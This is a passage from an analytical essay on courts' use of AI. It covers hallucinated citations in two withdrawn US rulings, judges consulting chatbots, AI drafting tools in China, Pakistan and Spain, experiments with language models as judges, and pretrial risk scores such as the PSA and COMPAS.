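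In March 2026 barristers instructed by Open Rights Group concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful, partly because applicants may have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, they stressed that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than merely index the originals. No court has yet ruled on that argument. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also points to a greater risk of misinterpretation when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English. If an interpreter or a program has already changed "I" to "we", even an accurate summary will repeat the mistake.

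### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors made with AI. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had ruled on a request by CorMedix, a drug company, to dismiss a lawsuit by its investors. The company's lawyers wrote to him that the ruling included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. They also wrote that it misreported the outcomes of cases, listing claims as having survived when the court had dismissed them. The ruling also contained errors about the facts of the case. According to Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, it attributed two statements to the defendants that their lawyers said nobody had alleged they made.

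Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and referred to four people who did not appear in it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. He replaced the order three days later and at first called the mistakes "clerical".

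Both judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against chambers policy. He had given his staff that policy only verbally, and has since put it in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the public case file. A second clerk must now review every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final version.

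Both judges also said that the court had issued an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. Their letters contain some almost identical sentences, including the one describing those checks. If the explanation is right, the errors remained because the review never took place. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name, which is the fact that matters most for deciding who made the ruling.

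In both cases the other side's lawyers found the errors. They had the time and money to look up every citation, and their clients had a strong interest in the result. An asylum seeker or a bail defendant without a lawyer would be unlikely to do the same. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) advises litigants to check any ruling against them for invented material, since this costs less than an appeal. It also quotes the federal courts' administrative office admitting that it does not systematically track such incidents, so there may be others. The office's interim guidance tells court staff to verify all AI output independently.

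Checking citations catches invented cases, and software can do much of that work. But if a research tool returned ten genuine rulings in favour of detention and missed the two strongest against it, every citation in the judge's order would still pass the check.

### Asking a chatbot for a fact or a meaning

Some judges have consulted chatbots openly. In 2024 a Dutch judge in Gelderland had to set compensation for a homeowner whose solar panels got less sun after a neighbour raised his roof. With help from ChatGPT, the judge estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, settled on 27.5, and put the average price of electricity at 0.30 euros per kilowatt-hour. The judge used both figures to calculate the compensation, so an error in either would have changed the amount.

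The judge named his source, so either party could check the numbers, but only after reading the judgment. It would have been fairer to let both sides comment on the figures before ruling, as a court would with an expert's estimate. A published price index would also have been a better source for the electricity price, because readers can see where its figures come from.

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has used chatbots to help work out what words ordinarily mean. In a 2024 insurance case, he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Later that year, he asked three models, ten times each, what it means to "physically restrain" someone. The meaning of the phrase affected the length of the sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The models' replies varied in wording but shared a core meaning. Newsom argued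 that models trained on vast amounts of everyday writing may be useful alongside dictionaries for showing how people ordinarily use a phrase.

In both cases he wrote a separate opinion, and the court's result did not depend on the chatbots. His method has some merit, since he published the questions and answers, and judges who consult dictionaries can also pick the one that suits them. But thirty similar replies are much weaker evidence than thirty people agreeing, because models trained on similar text are likely to make the same mistakes. A defendant who disagrees with the answer also cannot inspect the sentences behind it, whereas he could inspect a dictionary's examples or a searchable collection of texts.

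### The comparison with clerks and search engines

Judges have always relied on material that someone else selected. Clerks leave things out of their memos, and legal databases rank some cases above others. On this view, AI is one more assistant, and the judge remains responsible for the result. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that other judges and law professors see more to gain from using AI than from banning it.

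The argument succeeds against a total ban. Neals conceded that common research tools now have built-in AI that users cannot avoid, and the software that both chambers use to check citations also contains AI. The argument also shows that influence alone doesn't turn assistance into a determination, since a clerk's memo can influence a judge without being a determination.

It is weaker evidence that existing checks are enough. Judges learned to supervise people, who make mistakes such as missing a case or reading one too generously. The former federal judge Shira Scheindlin told the ABA Journal for *Who or what is to blame* that she had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case. A judge who trusts a polished memo because polish used to indicate careful work will be wrong more often when software wrote it.

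A clerk can also explain what she left out and why. A chatbot will produce an explanation if asked, but the explanation may not match how it produced the earlier answer. Each clerk works for one judge, so her blind spots affect only that judge's cases. When every caseworker in a country uses the same summarising tool, any type of fact it tends to omit will be missing from thousands of files. Sharing one tool could also be an advantage, because an authority that tests it properly can find such a pattern and fix it for everyone, which it could never do with thousands of individual note-takers. The Home Office already uses such tools at scale but has so far done little of this testing.

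In the two American cases, the AI assisted the clerk or the intern rather than filling the clerk's role, and in New Jersey the judge did not know about it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley replied that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges should meet the same standard. He is right that the judge must answer for the error. Requiring staff to disclose their AI use, as New South Wales does, could help a judge find an error in time. It might not have helped in New Jersey, where the intern had already broken a ban.

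## AI drafts of judgments and proposals to let AI decide cases

The two American judges had not asked for AI drafts, but some courts elsewhere give judges software that writes rulings, including the reasons. A few governments have considered letting software decide routine cases by itself. When a judge uses a drafting tool, her part in the decision depends heavily on whether she chooses the result before the software starts writing, so that the draft explains her decision, or afterwards, with a proposed result in front of her.

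### From the case file to a draft

A drafting system first converts the file into searchable text and picks out the parties, their claims and the facts each side relies on, then looks for the relevant law. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe how this works in JudgeGPT, an assistant they built for Pakistan's trial courts. Its library holds 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes, split into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When a judge types a request, a keyword search finds the ten best-matching passages, and a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family uses them to write an answer, with footnotes that let the judge open each passage. But a ruling that makes the decisive point in different words may rank below the top ten, in which case the model does not use it.

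The software also needs a result to write a judgment, because the reasons have to lead to that result. The judge can enter it, or the model can infer it from the case file. The software then fills in the court's template with the facts, law, reasoning and order, and the judge edits and signs the text.

In Yonas's bail case, the judge could type "release" or "detain" and the software would write an equally fluent draft for either. The draft for release would rely on his cousin's home, and the draft for detention would rely on his missing address. If she asked for a draft without choosing a result, it would probably order detention, because the case summary includes the phrase "no settled address".

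### Tools for judges who have already decided

The courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, use the best-known system for drafting judgments with AI. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes it as arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to generate opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect courts to keep this order even as the technology advances.

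Preparing a document now takes under five minutes instead of an hour, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three per working day, up by 249 from the year before. The court's figures include no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the software, or whether judges still read as much of each file. Zhao Juhua, the president of Shenzhen's intermediate court, said that judges review and modify the drafts and remain responsible for the ruling, Newsgd reports. Dozens more Chinese cities are due to get the system. The president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, restated in March 2026 that AI in trials must stay "assistive", according to Caixin Global (2026).

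Deciding first protects the judge from being swayed by a suggested result, but she may lose a check that writing used to provide. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that she cannot justify the result she had in mind, and changes it. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any result, so a judge who uses one may never run into that difficulty. Liu and Li warn that the procedure could reinforce what judges already believe, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. A court could reduce the risk by having the software first write the best case for the opposite result, though this would take up some of the time saved.

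Judges in China may also have less freedom to decide the outcome than this procedure suggests. Satterthwaite reports that courts there use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which rewards judges for conforming to the tools' output.

German courts have built narrower tools for mass claims, in which thousands of people sue over nearly the same facts. FRAUKE, at Frankfurt's local court, extracts details such as the flight number and length of delay from claims against airlines for delayed flights. Once the judge has decided a case, it helps her assemble the ruling from standard passages. OLGA, at the higher regional court in Stuttgart, groups appeals from the diesel emissions scandal by features such as engine type, so that judges can reuse reasoning from matching cases. Standard passages suit these claims because a judge who has decided one delayed-flight case has already answered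 most of the legal questions in the next. The main danger is that a claim that differs in one important respect ends up in the wrong group.

### Tools that suggest a result

In 2023 the intermediate court in Suzhou, near Shanghai, tested software that drafted rulings from case information in disputes over loans, employment and housing leases. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* reports a claimed accuracy of 70 per cent. If that means three drafts in ten were wrong, a judge had to check every draft to find them. Another Chinese tool, Xiao Baogong, predicts criminal sentences, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*. A judge who sees the prediction before settling on a sentence has a number to start from and has to find reasons to depart from it.

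Brazil's Supreme Court uses AI both before and after judges decide. Satterthwaite reports that a tool called VICTOR cuts the time needed to check whether an appeal is admissible from an average of 44 minutes to seconds. MARIA, a generative tool that the court introduced in December 2024, drafts the headnote that summarises a finished opinion, which can hardly affect the result. But it also drafts a first analysis of some constitutional complaints, which a judge may read before forming a view. American courts have been more cautious, which Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute partly to concerns over early risk assessment tools and partly to the decentralised way the courts govern themselves.

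### Spain's decree and the 2026 instruction

A Spanish statute, Royal Decree-law 6/2023 of December 2023, deals directly with drafting by court software. It distinguishes automated, proactive and assisted actions. An automated action needs no human involvement in the individual case. The decree allows such actions for simple steps that require no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages, issuing copies or declaring that a ruling has become final. Proactive actions are automated actions that the system starts itself, such as using data from one case file to send an alert in another. In an assisted action, the system generates all or part of a draft that can support a ruling. Under Article 57, such a draft is not a ruling and has no effect until the competent authority validates it.

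The Consejo General del Poder Judicial, which governs Spain's judges, added detailed rules for them in January 2026 in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. Software may generate a draft only if the judge wants one. She must be free to change all of it and must review it personally, completely and critically. For work on cases, judges may use only systems that the justice authorities or the council provide. They may not use AI to profile people, predict behaviour or assess risk unless the law expressly authorises it, so a Spanish judge would need that authorisation to ask her drafting tool how likely Yonas is to abscond.

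These rules specify who starts the tool and who approves its work, but not when the judge has to decide the case. She could request a draft before she opens the file, which the Shenzhen procedure would not allow. The instruction does prohibit using outputs that directly or indirectly condition a judge's freedom of judgement. Read literally, this would rule out most drafts, since even a draft she rejects gives her a starting point. She has to decide for herself how much influence a draft may have.

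The instruction also states that AI drafts never count as automated decisions. That label cannot settle whether they do under European data protection law, because in the SCHUFA ruling the CJEU looked at how the bank treated the score in practice. If a judge signed every draft without reading it, the judgments would lack the human review that the instruction requires.

A judge who breaks the rules can face discipline. In May 2026 the council opened proceedings against a provincial judge who had uploaded a whole case to ChatGPT, drafted the judgment with the chatbot's help and forgotten to delete his questions, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, the official handling the complaint proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine, arguing that AI had partly replaced the judge. The disciplinary commission concluded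 that he had used it as support and rejected the heavier penalty, ZOL FM reports. The distinction between support and replacement was harder to apply than the instruction's flat ban on putting case data into outside chatbots.

### Experiments with language models as judges

Several experiments have tested how a language model decides a case when given the same case documents as human judges. In *Judge AI* (first released in 2025), Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case about a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help at the crimes.

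The original researchers varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, and others received one that did not. The defendant either regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Only the precedent was legally relevant, but the human judges gave it little weight and ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done in another version of the experiment. Posner and Saran then prompted GPT to imitate federal judges, but it still did not decide as the human judges had.

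Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, so Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used an ordinary car accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and the court put her pain, suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. If the case was in Wyoming, a fixed rule pointed to the state where the accident happened, while in South Dakota a broader standard pointed to the state where both people lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions of the case.

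| Decision-maker | Followed the law | Favoured the sympathetic party |
|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges, with 50 minutes each | 52% of cases | No |
| GPT-5 | 100% | No |

With only two states to choose from, 52 per cent is barely better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason step by step before answering, and they did only slightly worse.

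The gap is large, but the test was narrow. The experiment's designers counted a decision as "correct" if it matched the result they derived from the legal doctrine. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some judges who departed from that result may have been using their discretion properly, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. All eight versions also concerned a single dispute in which another judge had already found the facts. In a bail hearing, finding the facts is often the hard part. Given Yonas's mistranslated file, GPT-5 could apply bail law perfectly and still detain him for having no address, when in fact he has one.

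*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. That would help defendants whose sentence now depends on which judge they get, but a model can also be consistently too harsh. Posner and Saran cite tests of earlier models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) in which some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions about which party should win. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that newer models have improved, at least where the law points to one answer.

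### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

The experiments above put a model in the judge's place, while the JudgeGPT trial gave working judges an assistant that could write drafts, but only on request. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the tool with training on how to use it, 180 to receive the tool with a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course.

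Training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges trained on it sent about 212 more prompts than judges without access, while those who had the tool but only the general course sent about 25 more. Courts with more trained judges also closed more cases. In a typical district, where about a fifth of the judges had the tool and the training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. The rate of appeals hardly changed.

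The estimated gain looks too large to come from the software alone. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have had to close nearly a third more cases, yet trained judges logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. The estimate compares whole districts, not individual judges, so part of the increase may have another cause. The appeal rate is also an incomplete measure of quality because it counts only challenges within the trial courts. It will take years to find out how often higher courts reverse the rulings.

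In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60 per cent of prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have reached a conclusion already and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning, or writing an order without much input from the judge. These are shares of prompts, not cases, so the number of rulings affected is unknown. Some judges asked the assistant for a decision even though they kept full authority to decide and the training stressed responsible use and checking the output.

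### Estonia's robot judge

People often cite Estonia as proof that a state has already let AI decide cases. The story began with a Wired article in March 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated it, reporting that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a robot judge. Other outlets added details, such as the 7,000-euro limit and the appeal to a human judge in Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*.

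Estonia had no project to develop an AI judge. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article about such a project misleading and denied that the public sector had even had that ambition. The ministry did plan to automate the payment order procedure, a simple way to collect debts, which one department of one court handles.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) explains that this procedure is now semi-automated. For claims of up to 8,000 euros, a computer generates an order from the information the parties supply. People still check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the debtor received the documents. The official description does not expressly tell the parties that the initial decision is semi-automatic. The software follows set steps and does not weigh arguments, so it is far from a robot judge. But if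 the debtor does not object, the creditor can enforce the order like a judgment. This is the same kind of default outcome that could keep Yonas in a cell over a weekend.

In Estonia's fast payment order procedure, courts cannot assess whether a claim is justified, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. Estonian courts stopped issuing these orders for payday loans after judges noticed that many of the lenders had not followed the principles of responsible lending. A borrower who should never have received the loan may also be too overwhelmed to object to the order. Estonian courts received 31,120 payment order matters in 2025, 34.3 per cent fewer than in 2024, Luha reports.

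Estonia's justice minister has announced a reform of the expedited payment order procedure that involves AI, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. The ministry is also interested in drafting tools. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by ministry adviser Lauri, lists initial drafts of judgments as a next step. Judges would keep final responsibility under the courts' development plan for 2024 to 2030.

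### The case for letting AI decide small claims

The best argument for AI adjudication is that it could reduce delay. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. A tenant who would wait three years to recover her deposit may reasonably prefer a quick decision by software. Without that option, she may not sue at all if a lawyer would cost more than the deposit. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicted that AI would make justice faster and its cost more proportionate, though he was speaking of legal work in general.

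Satterthwaite reports that some states already use or are considering automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints. Villu Kõve, chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, suggested in 2020 that AI might resolve some standard matters from start to finish if the law leaves no discretion, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals.

A right of appeal to a human makes the proposal safer only for people who use it. Suppose software decides 10,000 small claims and gets 200 wrong. If one in ten of the people wronged appeals successfully, a judge corrects 20 errors and 180 remain. This could still be an improvement if human judges would have made 500 errors. The experiments with car accidents and war crimes do not measure these error rates, because real small claims depend on missing receipts, bad photographs and conflicting memories.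 A court could estimate the rates by having software and judges decide the same claims separately, with only the judges' decisions taking effect.

### Objections that better models can and cannot answer

Satterthwaite argues that the human right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. This is her interpretation and does not bind states, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees such a tribunal without specifying that its members be human. She includes small claims because a litigant may depend heavily on the money. She also argues that nobody should be required to give up human adjudication, which seems to leave room for people to choose an AI decision. A full rehearing before a judge after an AI decision might also satisfy a right of access, but an appeal limited to points of law would not, since no human would have heard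 the litigant's account of the facts.

The other objections differ in whether technical progress can answer them.

| Objection | Can a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| It invents cases or facts | Yes, in principle |
| It answers the same question differently each time | Largely |
| It repeats biases in past decisions | Partly, but people must still agree on what counts as fair |
| It stops the law from developing | Partly |
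| A ministry or company controls it | No |
| Nobody answers for the decision | No |
| No person has listened to the parties | No |

The weaknesses at the top of the table are real but shrinking. Satterthwaite cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, and those products will keep changing. Some people she consulted argued that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions. That is already hard to maintain, because a model applied the law correctly in every version of a case that nearly half of the federal judges got wrong.

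The Victorian Law Reform Commission was concerned about the development of the law, and common law judges told Satterthwaite that they also feared it would stagnate. A more capable model might well solve part of this problem by proposing sensible new rules, but someone would still need the authority to adopt them. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who depart from the formal law for reasons of justice may help it to develop and keep public acceptance, so a perfectly obedient AI could harm the rule of law. Posner and Saran also ask whether developers should train a model to follow the formal law or the law as judges apply it. Whoever made that choice would set the degree of leniency for every litigant at once, whereas a judge who bends a rule does so in one case, and a higher court can reverse her.

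Accountability does not improve with accuracy either. If software decided a case, the losing party would have no one who had considered it and had to defend the result. That would be true even if the state accepted liability and compensated people for mistakes, which it could do and which would be more than many victims of judicial error get now. In a 2025 passage that Satterthwaite quotes, Pakistan's Supreme Court similarly traced the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Judges also told Satterthwaite that only a human finding of guilt can respect a criminal defendant's dignity.

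These objections are weaker when both sides freely choose the procedure. Two companies can already take a contract dispute to a private arbitrator, and it is hard to see why they should not choose software instead. The objections are strongest where the state imposes the decision and can take away someone's freedom. They also apply when a human judge signs AI drafts without reading them, because nobody has then listened to the defendant.

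## Risk scores given to judges as advice

A risk score estimates one thing about the defendant, unlike a draft judgment, which can deal with every issue in a case. The judge may disregard the score unless a law makes it binding. But the score often comes with a recommendation, and someone other than the judge has chosen which scores lead to which recommendations.

### Scoring a defendant by hand

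The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a newly arrested person is to miss court or face another arrest before trial. Dozens of American jurisdictions give it to judges, according to Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*. It uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six facts about past convictions, sentences and missed hearings. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that supports courts using the tool, lists the points for each fact, so anyone can work out a score on paper. (The initiative's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids official assessors to do this, to avoid human error.)

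Suppose police arrest Daniel, a 21-year-old, for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one conviction for a misdemeanour, the less serious class of American offence. Last year he missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant.

| Fact about Daniel | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
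| One misdemeanour conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No violent offence, now or before | – | 0 | 0 |
| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

Each range of points corresponds to a fixed score. Three or four points for missed hearings make a score of 4, and seven or eight points for new arrests make a score of 5. A defendant needs at least four points to get the violence flag. The pending charge adds more to Daniel's arrest score than anything else, although no court has convicted him of it.

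### How a local table turns the score into advice

The PSA itself does not recommend releasing or detaining anyone. The recommendation comes from a table that each jurisdiction draws up for itself. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, describe a simple one that Dane County, Wisconsin, used before revising it. If both scores were below 5, the table recommended a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise. Otherwise it recommended cash bail. (Some cases, including those with a violence flag, led to cash bail automatically.)

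Daniel's arrest score of 5 is just high enough for the stricter recommendation. If the county had set the limit for that score at 6, he would have received the milder one. The table below also applies the rules in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* and Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*.

| Rule | Recommendation for Daniel |
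|---|---|
| Dane County's former rule | Cash bail |
| The same rule, with the arrest limit raised from 5 to 6 | Signature bond |
| New Orleans | Release with intensive supervision |
| Boone County | Release with weekly check-ins |

Daniel is the same in every row. In Dane County he might have stayed in jail because he could not pay, while in Boone County he could have gone home and reported once a week. According to Boone County's table, 74 per cent of people with his arrest score are not arrested again. Whether a 26 per cent chance of arrest justifies demanding money from him is a policy choice, like the threshold in Yonas's case.

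Money also affects these tables through supervision budgets. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises officials to consider revising their table when the resources for supervising defendants grow or shrink. A county that hires more supervision staff might therefore recommend stricter conditions for the same defendant. The guide recommends that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and victim services help design the table, which at least gives the competing interests a say. But the judge who later reads "cash bail" on Daniel's report may not see the compromises that produced it.

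The initiative also argues, in *Responsible Use of the PSA*, that local officials' tables should never recommend detention or financial conditions, because detention requires strong procedural protections and the evidence does not show that money bail improves attendance or safety. New Orleans comes close to recommending detention by sending its highest-risk defendants to a detention hearing. If the initiative is right about money bail, Dane County's rule gave bad advice about Daniel, however accurately it predicted his behaviour.

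### What the score measures and what it omits

The PSA predicts events that appear in official records. A missed hearing counts if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, whether the defendant fled the country or overslept. A new arrest counts even if the police only issue a summons or the prosecutor later drops the charge. Undetected crimes do not count, so residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods may receive higher scores than other people for the same behaviour.

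The PSA also leaves out housing, work and family. This would have protected Yonas, whose missing address was a translation error, but it means that Daniel gets no credit for a stable home. The scores for missed hearings and new arrests also don't reflect how serious the current charge is. A first-time defendant accused of a serious violent crime can score very low, so many jurisdictions add separate instructions for such cases. For example, the Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2022) automatically raises the release conditions for people accused of assaulting a partner or family member.

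A judge can fill some of these gaps at a hearing. But in the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges made the first bail decision from documents alone. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they looked up and, in some cases, the PSA. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer had a chance to explain a missed hearing.

A deeper problem, according to Imai and colleagues, is that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases the defendant without bail, but not how bail would change the outcome. Some defendants will avoid arrest with or without bail, and others will be arrested in either case. Bail may prevent the arrest of some defendants and make arrest more likely for others.

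Suppose 26 of every 100 defendants like Daniel would face a new arrest after release. If cash bail prevented six of those arrests but led to four others, the county would have demanded money from 100 people to reduce arrests by two. If it prevented 20 and caused none, the case for bail would be much stronger. Daniel's score would be the same either way. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that compare the likely results of each option, but they have not built one for courts to use.

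### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was arrested again than to a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The tools' AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). AUC is the probability that, in a random pair of defendants where only one had the predicted outcome, the tool gave that defendant the higher risk score. Even at 0.73, a tool puts about 27 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. The scores are useful for dividing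 many defendants into broad groups, but they are weak evidence about any one defendant.

A high AUC also does not show that a tool's percentages are right. For that, the tool must be calibrated, meaning that of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, about 30 miss court or face arrest. If a calibrated tool's predictions were all doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent or from 20 to 40, the percentages would be badly wrong, but the AUC would not change because the tool would still rank people in the same order.

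Courts need to check the PSA's calibration locally because the same score can correspond to different arrest rates in different places. In Boone County's table, 70 per cent of people with the highest arrest score, 6, stay free of arrest. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department in California, lists the figure as 47 per cent. A Calaveras judge who relied on Boone County's percentage would greatly underestimate the risk.

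Local studies can measure these rates only among people who were released. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that new arrests in this group generally rose by a similar amount with each step up the arrest scale. Nobody knows how many of the people kept in jail would have returned to court, and an overestimate of risk did the most harm to them.

The evidence on tools for sentencing is no better. Fazel's *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* gives AUC values from 0.57 to 0.75 for the larger independent studies, most of which did not report calibration.

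Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas, not machine learning. The PSA's developers appear to have used logistic regression, a decades-old method for estimating how strongly each fact is associated with an outcome, and then rounded the results to whole points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine learning system in real use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex models may add little because they have few facts to work with, mainly age and criminal record.

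A modest formula can still be useful if judges are inconsistent without it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Different magistrates reached the same result in similar cases only about 55 per cent of the time. A public points table would at least give similar defendants the same starting point.

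But the study also found a good reason to keep the magistrates. Simple formulas could reproduce most of their decisions, but between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's rulings did not fit any good formula. When Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand, every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county or a detail missing from the data. A tool that uses only recorded data would miss such details.

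### Eric Loomis's sentence

The leading American ruling on risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. It scores offenders on scales from 1 to 10, using their criminal file and an interview. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections staff manage and treat offenders, and some courts later began using it at sentencing.

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history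 and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that he had a right to a sentence based on himself and not on a group, and that the tool took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but limited how courts may use the score.

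| A judge may use the score to help | A judge may not use the score to |
|---|---|
| Divert low-risk offenders from prison | Determine whether someone goes to prison |
| Assess whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective | Settle that question, as the determining factor |
| Set the conditions of probation and supervision | Determine how severe the sentence is |

These limits are hard to apply, because deciding whether to divert an offender from prison also means deciding whether to send him there. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation, and the alternative was prison.

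The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited COMPAS scores to assisting judges by requiring them to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge had discussed his record and the gravity of the offence, and later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS by weighing it with other factors, but may not rely on it.

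Requiring judges to give independent reasons is useful because an appeal court can check whether those reasons are adequate. The judge's statement about what he would have done without the score is much weaker evidence. He made it while Loomis was asking for a new sentence, and he may not have noticed the score's influence. Judges can also find independent reasons after the fact, since almost any long criminal record would support a severe sentence they had first reached with help from a score.

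### Warnings about a secret formula

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to include a written warning for judges. The warning must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that the tool compares offenders with a national sample, has not been validated for Wisconsin, and was not developed for sentencing.

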